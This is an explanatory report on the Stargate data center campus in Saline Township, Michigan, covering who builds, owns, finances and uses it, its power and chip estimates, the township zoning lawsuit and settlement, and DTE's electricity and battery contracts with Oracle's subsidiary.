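# The Saline Township Data Center in the OpenAI and Oracle Computing Buildout

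## What is being built in Saline Township, and for whom

The Saline campus is a data center under construction in Saline Township, a rural part of Washtenaw County in southeastern Michigan. It is part of Stargate, a program to build data centers for AI that OpenAI announced in January 2025 with Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank. The property developer Related Digital is putting up the buildings. Oracle will rent them, fill them with AI chips and run them, and OpenAI will use the computing power. Related Digital calls the campus The Barn, after an old red barn it is keeping at the Michigan Avenue entrance.

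### The site

Related Digital's project page, *Saline Township*, describes a 250-acre development with three single-story buildings of 550,000 square feet each, for a total of 1.65 million square feet, or about 38 acres under roof. It lists the capacity as over one gigawatt (a billion watts). *Saline Township Reviews Data Center Rezoning at Special Meeting*, a Sun Times News report on the developer's original request to the township, describes a slightly different layout, with three buildings of 540,000 square feet, an 80,000-square-foot building for nine generators, and a 100,000-square-foot warehouse. At the time, Related Digital had an agreement to buy 575 acres in the township and another 500 in neighboring Bridgewater Township. The company has promised to keep more than 750 acres as farmland, wetland and woodland.

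The Detroit contractor Walbridge is building the campus. At a ceremony on the site in June 2026, Oracle (2026) described the cooling system as a closed loop that releases its heat to the air, so the campus should use about as much water as an ordinary office building. Air carries heat away less efficiently than evaporating water does, so cooling takes more of the campus's power than it would at a site that evaporates water, leaving less for the computers.

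### From the building to the model

Related Digital is responsible for the shell, which is the finished building with its power and cooling, before the tenant installs any computers. RD Michigan Property Owner 1 LLC owns the land. DTE Electric (2025), the local utility, identified that company as developer, landowner and landlord in contracts it filed with the state's utility regulator. Related Digital, funds of the investment firm Blackstone, and lenders led by the bond manager PIMCO are financing the $16 billion campus. Related Digital's law firm, Kirkland & Ellis, confirmed in *Kirkland Advises Related Digital on Lease and Financing* (2026) that there is a lease alongside the financing, but gave neither its rent nor its length. One hint about the length is that Oracle has forecast local tax revenue for "the better part of two decades" and, in the same passage, added up the township's share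 "over the lease term."

Oracle holds its side of the lease through a subsidiary, Green Chile Ventures LLC. The Michigan Public Service Commission's notice, *U-21990 DTE Electric Special Contracts Public Hearing* (2025), describes the subsidiary as the company that "plans to lease and operate" the data center. Green Chile Ventures is also DTE's customer. It will pay for the electricity and the full cost of large batteries that DTE is adding to its system because of the campus. Oracle backs these payments with a parent guaranty, a promise to pay if the subsidiary does not.

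Oracle and DTE Electric have given different accounts of who will pay for the grid connection. In *Oracle is Set to Power on New Data Center in Michigan* (Pitcock, 2025), an Oracle senior vice president wrote that Oracle would pay for new transmission lines and a substation on the site. DTE told the regulator that it expected the substation to cost about $300 million. The landlord would contribute $40 million, and DTE would propose adding the rest to its rate base, the pool of investment that a utility recovers from its customers through their bills. Customers also pay for transmission through a charge on their bills. Oracle will be one of the largest of those customers and will pay accordingly, but that differs from buying the equipment outright. DTE argues that Oracle's payments over the years will more than cover the added cost.

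Oracle's main spending on the site begins after Related Digital hands over a shell. Pitcock called Oracle the "future tenant" and wrote that it would operate the data center and equip it for "our customer, OpenAI." In *OpenAI Stargate Michigan*, the research group Epoch AI, which tracks large data centers through satellite images and public filings, lists Oracle as the owner of the site's chips. Oracle's tax request also suggests that it will own the equipment. WXYZ's *Saline Township to vote on 12-year tax break* (2026) reported that Oracle asked the township for a 50 percent cut in both real and personal property taxes, and personal property covers equipment rather than land and buildings.

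Oracle has not said which chips it will use or how many. They will probably cost more than the rest of the data center. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a rule of thumb of about $38 billion of capital for each gigawatt of power for computers, with $26 billion for servers and networking and $12 billion for land, buildings and utility works. On that split, about two thirds of the cost of a working AI data center is outside the developer's budget.

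OpenAI is last in the chain and, on the public record, owns neither the buildings nor the chips. It pays Oracle for computing. Oracle has discussed that relationship in general terms, most recently in November 2026. *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise* (Dina, 2026) reports that Oracle then rejected any suggestion that the funding was incomplete. The two companies have not disclosed how much OpenAI will pay for this campus, or for how long. Oracle described the project as "purpose-built exclusively for Oracle and OpenAI," which rules out other tenants but leaves open whether OpenAI gets every chip. Epoch AI lists OpenAI as the only user, but warns that the terms on which AI companies rent any given site are often secret.

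Money flows in the opposite direction from the building work. OpenAI pays Oracle, Oracle pays the landlord and DTE, and the landlord pays its lenders and shareholders, presumably out of the rent. These obligations do not all change together. Under the terms in the Michigan Public Service Commission's *MPSC approves DTE Electric energy contracts for data center* (2025), Oracle's subsidiary owes DTE a minimum bill even if the computers draw less power than planned, whatever the reason.

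### Gigawatts and chips

People in the industry describe a data center's size by the power it consumes, partly because the developer and the utility have to agree on the power supply years before anyone installs a computer. The agreed figure is then fixed. Oracle can delay the date on which the Saline campus reaches its full load, but it cannot reduce that load while the contract runs. The chips are chosen later, and each new generation does more computing per watt, so a count of chips made at the groundbreaking would be out of date by the opening. Power also gives a rough idea of cost, since the price of AI chips per watt has hardly changed from one generation to the next, according to Epoch AI's figures.

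A data center's size in gigawatts can refer to either its facility power or its IT power. Facility power is all the electricity the site can draw, including for cooling and lighting, while IT power is the part that reaches the computers. The regulator put the Saline campus's facility power at 1,383 megawatts, which DTE rounds to 1.4 gigawatts. Epoch AI projects 988 megawatts of IT power.

The 988 is an estimate, and the way Epoch AI probably arrived at it is easy to reconstruct. Its method relates the two measures by a ratio known as peak power usage effectiveness, or peak PUE:

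facility power = IT power × peak PUE

Epoch AI assumes a ratio of total power to computing power of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon, whose buildings are unusually efficient, and 1.4 for everyone else unless it has better evidence. Dividing DTE's supply of 1,383 megawatts by 1.4 leaves 988 megawatts for the computers. If the campus were as efficient as a Google site, about 1,150 megawatts would be left. The air cooling makes that unlikely, but the choice of ratio changes the estimate by more than 160 megawatts.

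Neither kind of power directly measures computing capacity, so Epoch AI estimates it in H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia chip that became the standard for AI work after 2022. It estimates which chips the owner is likely to have at the time and how many of them the IT power will support. It then multiplies that number by each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, the low-precision format common in training large models, and divides by the speed of one H100, about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. For the Saline campus, this gives 2.88 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2028, which is a measure of computing capacity rather than a count of chips. That is roughly 340 watts of IT power per H100-equivalent, while a real H100 is rated at up to 700 watts before counting the rest of the server. The projection therefore assumes that Oracle will install much newer chips, since older ones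 would provide considerably less computing for the same power.

The choice of measure matters when adding sites together, because a total that combines DTE's figure for this campus with IT power for another mixes two different quantities. OpenAI's running total for Stargate was "nearly 7 gigawatts" in September 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). Five weeks later, OpenAI's *Expanding Stargate to Michigan* (2025) announced the Saline campus at more than one gigawatt and raised the total to "over 8 gigawatts," without specifying which measure it used. By June 2026, OpenAI's *Building the infrastructure for the Intelligence Age in Michigan* (2026) listed the campus at 1 gigawatt, which is close to Epoch AI's IT figure and well below DTE's.

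The campus's share of a larger agreement can be miscalculated in the same way. OpenAI counts the campus toward its agreement with Oracle, under which Oracle is to supply 4.5 gigawatts of additional Stargate capacity. The campus makes up about 31 percent of that total if it is measured in facility power, or about 22 percent if it is measured in IT power. Comparing DTE's figure with an agreement written in IT power would overstate the campus's share by two fifths, and the mistake would be hard to spot because both figures use the same unit.

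### What the computing is for

OpenAI needs computing power mainly to train and serve models. In training, a very large number of chips work together for weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers until it performs well. Serving, which engineers call inference, means running the finished model each time a person or program sends it a request. A big training run benefits from having many chips in one place with fast connections between them. Serving is easier to divide among sites because each request needs only a small group of chips. The same hardware can do both jobs, and its owner can switch it between them as needs change.

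Neither OpenAI nor Oracle has said whether the Saline campus will train models, serve them, or both. At the June ceremony, OpenAI wrote that more computing supports better models and that better infrastructure lowers the cost of delivering them. That remark covers both uses but was about computing in general. In WJR's *Oracle Details Benefits, Resource Plans for Saline Data Center Project* (2026), Oracle officials named health care, agriculture and transportation as fields the campus could help. DTE told its regulator only that the customer would manage, store, process and distribute data, which is true of any data center.

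Oracle's best-known remark about the campus is no more specific. On April 24, 2026, Related Digital (2026) and Blackstone announced in a press release that investors had agreed to finance the buildings. In the release, Mahesh Thiagarajan, an executive vice president at Oracle's cloud division, said that the project reflected a commitment to Michigan and to "powering the future of AI in the United States." Blackstone and Bank of America made similar statements. The next day, Michigan Public's *Saline Township data center* (2026) reported Oracle as saying that the data center "will power" that future, a slightly stronger claim than Thiagarajan's statement of commitment.

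The phrase gives no quantity or date, so it can't be confirmed or refuted as it stands. More specific questions are how much of OpenAI's planned computing the campus would supply, and whether that share would change as OpenAI and its partners add sites elsewhere. A date would also need to specify which stage of the project it refers to. Related Digital can deliver a building shell on schedule while DTE is still raising the power supply toward the full 1,383 megawatts, and even a fully powered shell does no computing until Oracle has bought and installed the chips. When Epoch AI updated its page in May 2026, no computing was running at the campus.

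The strength of the commitments to the campus varies by contract. Oracle's obligations to DTE are on file with the state, though the public copy is partly redacted. The investors have signed on to a $16 billion project. OpenAI's obligation to Oracle is the reason for the campus, but its terms for this site remain private.

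## January to October 2025: how Michigan joined the program

### A pledge in dollars, then a contract in gigawatts

On January 21, 2025, OpenAI announced Stargate, a new company that would invest $500 billion in AI infrastructure in the United States over four years, $100 billion of it immediately. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) lists SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX as the initial equity investors. SoftBank was responsible for finances and OpenAI for operations. Construction had already started in Texas. Ten days after the announcement, the partners invited proposals from companies that could provide land and power.

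The written announcement set no target in gigawatts. OpenAI has since treated 10 gigawatts as part of the January pledge, and used that figure in *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* (July 22, 2025). By then, OpenAI was also using the name Stargate for all its data center partnerships, including those with SoftBank and the cloud company CoreWeave.

In July, Oracle and OpenAI announced an agreement to develop 4.5 gigawatts of capacity on top of their first campus, in Abilene, Texas, for a total of more than five gigawatts and two million chips. They did not say where they would build it. Engadget's *OpenAI partners with Oracle to built out 4.5 gigawatts* relayed a Bloomberg report that Texas, Michigan, Wisconsin and Wyoming were under consideration, so Michigan was a candidate at least three months before anyone announced the Saline campus.

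The companies also did not give a price, though part of it was probably already public. Fierce Network's *Oracle poised for explosive growth with $30B cloud deal* covered a securities filing in which Oracle disclosed a contract worth more than $30 billion a year from its fiscal 2028, which begins in June 2027. Oracle did not name the customer. On September 10, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle over about five years. The contract starts in 2027 and covers 4.5 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's summary, *OpenAI signs $300 billion cloud contract with Oracle, according to WSJ*.

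OpenAI confirmed the $300 billion agreement on the day of the Journal's report, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Oracle strike $300B cloud computing deal to power AI* (2025). Two weeks later, OpenAI (2025) described a partnership exceeding $300 billion "over the next five years." Taken literally, that means until 2030, but a five-year contract starting in 2027 would run until about 2032. The companies have not published the contract, so its end date is uncertain by roughly two years.

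The average payment is $60 billion a year. If the first year brings in a little over $30 billion, the other four must average about $67 billion. SiliconANGLE explained that payments rise because Oracle's revenue grows as more data centers come online. The average price per gigawatt is about $13.3 billion a year. If the 4.5 gigawatts is facility power, the Saline campus, with 1,383 megawatts, would account for about $18 billion a year. If it is IT power, Epoch AI's estimate of 988 megawatts for the campus gives about $13 billion. These estimates are rough, since neither company has put a price on any single site.

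### What OpenAI and Oracle gained

The contract gave OpenAI computing power that it could not have bought outright. A shortage of computing had been slowing its work on new models, and in June 2025 its revenue was running at about $10 billion a year, a sixth of the average annual payment to Oracle. Under the contract, Oracle buys the chips and OpenAI pays for their use over time. At Abilene in September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that chips were a huge part of the cost and hard to pay for up front, because revenue arrives over the months that customers use them (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI plans to build 5 giant U.S. ‘Stargate’ datacenters*). He was talking about a separate plan with the chipmaker Nvidia, but he compared it to the way customers "pay as we go" for cloud services, and the Oracle contract is for a cloud service.

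The contract seemed likely to transform Oracle, which had come late to cloud computing. In the quarter ending August 31, Oracle added $317 billion to its remaining performance obligations, or contracted revenue it had not yet earned. Most of that came from OpenAI, according to the Journal. Oracle's shares had their biggest one-day rise since 1992.

The same contract tied much of Oracle's future to one unprofitable customer. Oracle's debt was already 427 percent of its equity, compared with 32 percent at Microsoft, and SiliconANGLE expected it to borrow more to buy the chips. Within a week, *Why OpenAI’s $300 billion deal with Oracle has set the ‘AI bubble’* (Nolan, 2025) reported renewed fears of a bubble. Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, was less worried because he thought Oracle could use the capacity for other customers if OpenAI did not meet its commitment. To do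 that, Oracle would need to find $60 billion a year of new demand, probably in a market weakened by OpenAI's trouble.

### Why one contract led to several developers

Oracle can supply the computing capacity it owes OpenAI from any number of sites. Each site needs land, a source of power, local permission and a builder, and any of these can take years. At Abilene, OpenAI's first workloads were running less than a year after groundbreaking, but Oracle did not expect all eight buildings to be complete until the middle of 2026. Developing sites one at a time would be too slow, so Oracle needed several developers at once who already had land and a plan for power.

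Oracle (2025) listed its partners in a fact sheet marked confidential but posted on the website of Texas congressman Jodey Arrington. Crusoe was developing the Abilene site, Vantage Data Centers the one in Shackelford County, Texas, and STACK Infrastructure the one in Doña Ana County, New Mexico. Related Digital joined them in October with the Saline campus.

Renting the Saline buildings also leaves Oracle more borrowing capacity for chips. Using several developers spreads the risk of delay. The Shackelford and Doña Ana campuses were to generate their own electricity from gas on site, while the Saline campus would draw power from DTE. A shortage of gas engines would therefore delay the first two but not Saline, and delays at DTE would not affect the other two. All the sites would still depend on Oracle being able to pay for the chips.

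### The September sites

On September 23, OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank named five new sites, chosen from more than 300 proposals in over 30 states. Three were Oracle's: Shackelford County, Doña Ana County and an unnamed place in the Midwest, which OpenAI identified on October 22 as a Vantage site in Wisconsin. SoftBank was to develop the other two, in Lordstown, Ohio, and Milam County, Texas. Together, those two could reach 1.5 gigawatts within 18 months. OpenAI said the five sites, Abilene and the CoreWeave projects came to nearly 7 gigawatts and more than $400 billion over three years. It expected to secure the full 10 gigawatts by the end of 2025.

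OpenAI and Oracle described the Oracle part of this total differently. OpenAI wrote that the three new Oracle sites, plus a possible 600-megawatt expansion near Abilene, could deliver over 5.5 gigawatts. Oracle gave the same figure but included the main Abilene campus in it.

Oracle's version, in which the 5.5 gigawatts include the main Abilene campus, fits the other numbers better. Adding SoftBank's 1.5 gigawatts gives about 7, which matches the "nearly 7" that OpenAI announced that day. If Abilene, at about one gigawatt, were counted separately, the total would be about 8. Subtracting Abilene from the 5.5 also leaves about 4.5 gigawatts, the size of the July agreement. By that reckoning, Oracle and OpenAI had found sites for the whole agreement before they announced Michigan.

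### The township's refusal and the lawsuit

At that point, Related Digital was still trying to get permission to build in Saline Township, on land zoned for farming. In early August, the company asked the township's planning commission to rezone 575 acres as industrial, and on August 12 the commission voted 5–2 against the change (The Sun Times News, 2025). The township board put off its decision the next day. One trustee objected that the developer wanted the rezoning done in 30 days, when it normally takes three to six months (Sheldon, 2025, *Saline Township Board Delays Related Digital Data Center Rezoning Decision to September*).

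The board refused the request on September 10 by four votes to one. According to Planet Detroit (2025), the treasurer's reasons were that the project conflicted with the township's master plan and that fire and emergency services were not ready for it. Two days later, Related Digital's land company and the landowners sued in Washtenaw County Circuit Court.

The plaintiffs' main claim was exclusionary zoning. A local government in Michigan may not completely ban a lawful and economically viable land use if suitable land exists and there is a "demonstrated need" for the use (Michigan Public, 2026). Saline Township's zoning rules included an industrial category that would have allowed a data center, but the township had not assigned any land to it. Inside Climate News' *Data Center Developer Takes a Small Michigan Farming Community to Court* quotes the plaintiffs calling the category "mere window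 dressing." They also argued that the refusal was arbitrary and violated due process.

The township's lawyers thought the case would be hard to win. One of them, David Landry, told residents that the need for a data center could be judged across the surrounding area, possibly the whole county, according to The Sun Times News (2025). The landowners were also preparing to add a claim for damages. The township has about 2,300 residents, and its lawyers had mentioned a $50 million judgment against another Michigan community in a zoning dispute. Another township attorney, Fred Lucas, called the settlement "the lesser of two evils." WEMU's *Saline Township approves consent agreement for rejected data center* (2025) reported his warning not to take the vote to settle as support for the project.

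That vote took place on October 1, again by four to one, with only the township supervisor against. In August, Related Digital had offered $3.1 million for the fire service, a community fund and cemetery repairs. The Saline Post's *Saline Township Board Approves Consent Agreement to Avoid Lawsuit, Awaits Response* reports that by October 1 the offer was $9 million, including money for farmland preservation, and that the board asked for $14 million before agreeing. The company accepted. The $14 million is 0.2 percent of the $7 billion that the press soon reported as the project's cost.

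Public records show that Saline Township posted notices for special meetings on September 24, to discuss the lawsuit, and October 1, and for a board meeting on October 15. The court entered the consent judgment, a settlement with the force of a court order, the same day as the board meeting. The minutes of October 1 suggest that the board voted behind closed doors, but in early 2026 a judge who rejected a resident's attempt to reopen the case found from the video that the board had voted in an open meeting, Planet Detroit reported.

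The dispute delayed Related Digital by about five weeks, from the refusal to the judgment, and had a more lasting effect on what the company could build. Sheldon (2025) reported in *Saline Township Settles Lawsuit As Data Center Project Moves Forward* that the judgment ties the campus to a site plan dated August 14, 2025, and forbids expansion. It also rules out cooling that evaporates large amounts of water. Related Digital had already proposed to cool without water, but now it could not switch to that kind of cooling to save electricity. The terms the board approved on October 1 also barred a power plant on the property. Oracle can't add a fourth building here to make up for a shortfall elsewhere, and if the utility is late, it can't install gas generators to run the campus, as at the Texas and New Mexico sites.

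When the township settled, neither Oracle nor OpenAI was publicly known as a user of the site, and the public did not yet know that the project belonged to Stargate. At the August hearing, Related Digital's chief executive, Brent Behrman, said that only about five companies could use a data center of that size, and gave Microsoft, Meta, Oracle, Google and Amazon as examples (Sheldon, 2025, *Saline Twp Planning Commission Tables Related Digital Rezoning Decision*). In late October, after the judgment, Inside Climate News could still describe the client only as a "large American publicly-traded technology company." That description fits Oracle but not OpenAI, whose shares were not publicly traded.

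### The October announcement and the running total

The companies publicly identified themselves on October 30, fifteen days after the judgment. Related Digital's parent, Related Companies, published the joint release, *OpenAI, Oracle and Related Digital announce Stargate data center site in Michigan*. In it, Related Companies' chief executive, Jeff Blau, said the project was "exclusively for Oracle." The release also described the campus as part of the 4.5-gigawatt agreement. Construction was to begin in early 2026 if the state's utility regulator approved DTE's contracts to supply the power.

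Adding Michigan raised OpenAI's totals from nearly 7 gigawatts to more than 8, and from more than $400 billion to more than $450 billion. The campus accounts for roughly all of the extra gigawatt. The extra $50 billion is harder to attribute to the site, because both totals are rounded and the companies did not disclose what they would spend there. But it is consistent with the figure of around $50 billion per gigawatt that Soni and Sriram attributed to industry executives, and with the original pledge of $500 billion for 10 gigawatts.

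WRE News' *Related to Build $7 Billion Michigan Data Center for OpenAI-Oracle’s Stargate Project* (2025) used the $7 billion figure for the data center that Related was to construct, which was a much smaller part of the work. If both numbers are about right, most of the $50 billion was for computers and other equipment that Oracle would have to buy.

The table lists the sites behind the October total and whether each counts toward the 4.5-gigawatt agreement.

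| Site | Developer or partner | Capacity announced or reported in 2025 | Part of the 4.5-gigawatt agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas, main campus | Crusoe | About 1 GW | No, the agreement is additional to it |
| Expansion near Abilene | Not stated | 0.6 GW, described as potential | Apparently |
| Shackelford County, Texas | Vantage | No separate figure in the September announcement | Apparently |
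| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | STACK | No separate figure in the September announcement | Apparently |
| Wisconsin | Vantage | No separate figure in the September announcement | Apparently |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Related Digital | More than 1 GW | Yes |
| Lordstown, Ohio, and Milam County, Texas | SoftBank | 1.5 GW together | No |

Michigan is the clearest case because the companies explicitly included it in the agreement. OpenAI and Oracle listed the sites marked "apparently" directly after describing the agreement, but did not explicitly say that those sites would fulfill it. CoreWeave is missing from the table because OpenAI did not mention its projects in October. The October total combined Michigan with "six previously announced" Oracle and SoftBank sites. September's total included CoreWeave, so the two totals may not cover the same projects, and OpenAI has not said how much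 CoreWeave contributed.

The combined capacity of the Oracle sites also exceeds the 4.5 gigawatts in the agreement. The sites named in September, excluding the main Abilene campus, already totaled about 4.5 gigawatts, and Michigan raises the total to at least 5.5. Without the possible Abilene expansion, the total is still about 4.9 gigawatts.

One explanation for the gap between the sites' 5.5 gigawatts and the agreement's 4.5 is that the site figures are maximums and Oracle was arranging more capacity than it owed, in case some sites shrank or ran late. OpenAI's wording in September, "up to 4.5 gigawatts," is consistent with that. Another is that the companies measured the sites in facility power and the agreement in IT power, which covers only the computers. At an efficient site, facility power is about 1.2 times IT power, so 5.5 gigawatts would leave about 4.6 for the computers. The published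 figures do not show which explanation is right. If Oracle did have a surplus, it could lose a good part of the Saline campus and still meet its contract; otherwise, it would have to replace whatever it lost.

### The reasons given for Michigan

At the August hearing, Related Digital gave the earliest explanation for the location, saying that the property is near substations owned by DTE and by ITC, the company that runs the region's high-voltage lines. In October, OpenAI said similarly that DTE would serve the campus with "existing excess transmission capacity." OpenAI said this mainly to reassure people about local supply, but using spare capacity would also avoid the years it can take to build new lines.

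Governor Gretchen Whitmer's office gave different reasons in *Gov. Whitmer on Stargate Announcement from OpenAI, Oracle, & Related Digital* (2025). It said the companies chose Michigan for its construction and technology workers and for two nearby universities that could train more. It called legislation Whitmer had signed to lower the cost of building AI infrastructure "another key factor." Tomich's *Tax breaks, power lines help Michigan lure Stargate* (2025) reported that the law, which was less than a year old, gave data center developers large tax breaks. The timing fits the office's account, since the law was in place before Oracle and OpenAI signed their agreement in July, though a governor has an obvious interest in crediting her own law.

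Oracle and OpenAI were vaguer in the joint release. Oracle's Mahesh Thiagarajan praised the state's industrial history, and Peter Hoeschele, OpenAI's vice president of industrial compute, talked about supply chains and jobs. Neither mentioned taxes. The companies have not published a comparison with the sites they turned down, so outsiders cannot rank the reasons. Power was probably essential, because few places can connect a gigawatt within two or three years, while many states offer tax breaks and have construction workers.

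Transmission lines with spare capacity can carry electricity to the campus, but DTE still has to generate or buy it. In *Massive data center project announced for Michigan*, a DTE spokeswoman told Carmody that the campus's 1.4 gigawatts equaled about a quarter of the utility's current capacity. She expected the load to build up over two to three years.

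## November and December 2025: the electricity contracts and the delivery date

On October 31, 2025, the day after the companies announced the campus, DTE asked the Michigan Public Service Commission to approve two contracts with Oracle's subsidiary, Green Chile Ventures. The primary supply agreement covers the campus's electricity, and the energy storage agreement covers DTE's new batteries. DTE and Green Chile had signed both contracts on October 22, a week after the court entered the consent judgment. The commission approved them on December 18, with conditions.

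### Nineteen years of minimum payments

The supply agreement commits DTE to keep 1,383 megawatts available for the campus until February 28, 2045. Oracle's subsidiary can extend it twice, by ten years each time. DTE Electric asked for much more than it does of an ordinary industrial customer:

| Term | Saline campus | DTE's standard rate for large customers |
|---|---|---|
| Length | About 19 years | 5 years |
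| Minimum demand billed | 80 percent of contracted capacity | 50 to 65 percent, depending on the charge |
| Payment for leaving early | Minimum charges for the rest of the first ten years at full load, or for two years if that is more | None specified |

The minimum applies to demand charges, which are monthly fees based on a customer's peak power draw rather than its total electricity use. In the contract's sample figures, the minimum at full capacity is $19.03 million a month, or about $228 million a year. That works out to about $17.20 a month per kilowatt on 1,106 megawatts, which is 80 percent of the contracted capacity. Oracle's subsidiary also pays for the electricity it uses.

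If the customer left just after reaching full load in December 2027, it would owe about $2.3 billion. The exit payment then falls by $19 million a month until late 2035, levels off at $457 million, and shrinks to nothing over the contract's last two years. The largest exit payment is about 6 percent of the $37.4 billion that Epoch AI expects the finished campus to cost, including computers. That spending would give Oracle and its landlord a stronger reason to stay than the electricity contract does.

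The Michigan Public Service Commission also required DTE to reduce or interrupt the campus's supply first if a regional power shortage forces it to cut customers off. The commission says a lack of generating capacity has not forced such a cut in Michigan since the regional electricity market began.

### Full power in 2027 or 2028

DTE told the commission that the campus would start drawing power in January 2027 and reach full load by December 2027. Oracle's subsidiary can delay any of the steps in between by up to 12 months in total, which could push full load back to December 2028. The contract's end date stays the same, so using the whole delay would cut the time at full load from about 17 years to about 16.

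Epoch AI projects that all three buildings will be operating on December 31, 2028. It based that date on DTE's filing, adding the optional year to the December 2027 date for full power. The projection therefore assumes that Oracle will use all the time the contract allows. It isn't based on an independent estimate of how fast Walbridge can build or how soon Oracle can get chips.

Press reports have generally used the earlier date. The Saline Post's *Saline Township Residents Disappointed by MSPC Decision on DTE Data Center Contracts* reported that the electric load would reach full capacity by December 2027. That date comes from the power schedule and may not be when construction ends. In February 2026, Oracle spokesman Michael Egbert said that construction was "on schedule as planned," according to Bloomberg's *Michigan AG Urges Revisit on Oracle Data Center Power Plan* (2026). His statement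 is compatible with either 2027 or 2028. Related Digital could also finish the buildings in 2027 while Oracle was still installing computers in 2028.

The contract limits an early opening more than a late one. DTE has no obligation to provide full power before December 2027, so a campus that was ready sooner might have to wait. If Oracle is still short of chips after December 2028, it can leave the power unused and pay the minimum of $19 million a month. Oracle's larger loss would be revenue from OpenAI, whose contract implies payments of more than $1 billion a month for a site this size, if the price per gigawatt is the same everywhere.

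### Why DTE needs batteries to serve the campus

Sources often put the campus's load at a quarter of DTE's, but they use different baselines. Michigan Public described it as about 25 percent of the utility's "current peak capacity," much as DTE's spokeswoman had in October. Shaver (2025), in *Michigan’s Data Center Boom Demands a Clean Energy Strategy*, wrote that the campus would increase DTE's load by 25 percent. If 1,383 megawatts is a quarter of DTE's load, the total is about 5.5 gigawatts. That is probably closer to DTE's average annual load than to its peak, which comes on hot afternoons when air conditioners are running. The campus's share of the peak is therefore likely to be well under 25 percent. Its share of the electricity DTE supplies over a year could be that high, because a data center runs day and night. At full load, it would use about 12 terawatt-hours a year.

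DTE's existing plants have spare output at night and in mild weather, but supplying the campus is harder during the few hours when other customers' demand is highest. The regional grid operator, the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), requires DTE to have enough capacity for its expected peak plus a reserve. A constant load adds nearly its full size to that peak. DTE projected that its existing resources would fall short of the requirement in at least some seasons once the campus was connected.

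Batteries can fill that gap by charging when power is plentiful and discharging at the peak. MISO credits each type of resource according to how much it can be relied on when supply is tight. For the summer of 2030, DTE cited expected credits of about 96 percent of rated capacity for storage, 10.5 percent for wind and 4.8 percent for solar. The storage agreement allows up to 1,383 megawatts of batteries, matching the campus's load, which would count as about 1,330 megawatts at the storage rate. DTE would need almost 28 gigawatts of solar panels for the same credit. It also said it could build batteries in time for the campus's power schedule.

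Batteries don't generate electricity, though, and they return slightly less than they take in. DTE will still have to burn more fuel or buy more power to supply the 12 terawatt-hours. Grid batteries also typically run for only a few hours at full output, so they would provide limited help in a shortage lasting days. DTE left the question of new power plants to its next long-term resource plan, due by December 2026. It said it would not delay closing its Monroe power plant to serve the campus. Two of Monroe's four units are due to retire in 2028, when the campus may be reaching full load.

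DTE expects to own about 65 percent of the batteries and to contract with other companies for the rest. Oracle's subsidiary pays the actual cost of each project over 15 years and receives what the batteries earn in MISO's markets. The subsidiary cannot choose to end the storage agreement, and if it defaults, it owes everything DTE has not yet recovered.

The Michigan Public Service Commission approved the first 332 megawatts of energy storage for the campus, about a quarter of the total, on March 27, 2026. According to its *Order* (2026), DTE will build them at three sites in Branch, Montcalm and Gratiot counties and expects them to be operating by the second quarter of 2027. T&D World's *Michigan Public Service Commission Approves Six Energy Storage Projects Totaling 1,332 MW* gave a much larger total because it included projects that DTE had already planned for its other customers. The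 remaining 1,051 megawatts for the campus still needed the commission's approval.

The three projects cost an average of $14.40 per kilowatt per month, or about $57 million a year. At the same price, the full 1,383 megawatts would cost about $239 million a year and $3.6 billion over 15 years, before subtracting market earnings. Oracle's subsidiary would therefore pay about as much for the batteries as it would in minimum demand charges.

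### Whether other customers will save $300 million

DTE argues that much of a utility's spending, such as the cost of existing power plants and wires, hardly depends on how much electricity it sells. A large new customer pays part of those costs, leaving less for everyone else to pay. DTE estimated that the campus would bear about 18 percent of the utility's total costs. The batteries are billed separately, so their cost would not reduce that contribution.

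The commission, citing DTE's calculations, put the net benefit to other customers at about $300 million, but its announcement did not specify a period. Bridge Michigan reported the figure as an annual saving. According to Michigan Environmental Council, Natural Resources Defense Council and Sierra Club's *Brief of Appellants* (2026), DTE forecast a saving of close to zero in 2026, rising to almost $300 million in 2029 before starting to decline. By that account, $300 million is the benefit in the best year, so multiplying it by the length of the contract would greatly overstate the total.

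The costs are easier to estimate than the savings. After the landlord's contribution, DTE will have about $260 million to recover for the substation, and its transmission provider expects to spend about $200 million on upgrades. Together these come to about $460 million, which is consistent with the "nearly $500 million in upfront costs" that Davidson (2026) attributed to environmental advocates. The annual cost would initially be about $35 million for the substation and $30 million for transmission.

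The minimum payments would more than cover these two items. If the campus were under contract at full capacity but used no electricity, DTE would collect $228 million a year against initial costs of $65 million. This is good evidence for commission chair Dan Scripps's claim to WXYZ that customers would be protected even if AI proved to be a bubble and the load never appeared. However, the comparison assumes that Oracle pays, and it leaves out the cost of renewable energy. State law requires DTE to supply a rising share of its sales from renewable sources, so selling more electricity means building more of them. DTE said that the campus might require from 443 to 3,247 megawatts of new solar. It used about 1,800 megawatts in its savings estimate but did not publish the cost. If DTE built much of that and the campus then stood idle, the minimum payments might not cover the cost.

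Attorney General Dana Nessel argues that no one outside DTE and the commission can check the $300 million savings estimate. The public copies of the contracts are heavily redacted, and DTE did not make its savings analysis public. Commissioner Katherine Peretick said that the commissioners and their staff had reviewed both contracts in full, according to the Michigan Public Service Commission's *Minutes of the Regular Commission Meeting* (2025). The environmental groups reply that the regulators saw the contracts and the savings analysis only through a read-only website, where they could not test the formulas behind the numbers. That is a serious weakness in the evidence for the estimate, but it doesn't show that the true figure is lower or that customers will lose money.

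Nessel and the environmental groups make a more specific objection about businesses that buy electricity from another supplier and pay DTE only to deliver it. In its October testimony, DTE said that the cost of service would fall for every class of customer. In November, it filed a table of projected rates that, according to the groups, shows delivery charges rising for all classes and generation charges falling. Businesses that use other suppliers would pay the higher delivery charge without getting the lower generation charge. The table doesn't show that households would lose overall, but the law may not require evidence of that.

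### The challenge to the approval

Michigan law normally requires a hearing, known as a contested case, before a utility can make a rate change that raises customers' costs. Other parties can demand documents and question the utility's witnesses. The commission may skip the hearing if the change "will not result in an increase in the cost of service" to customers. It did so here and decided the matter in seven weeks, while most major cases take about ten months.

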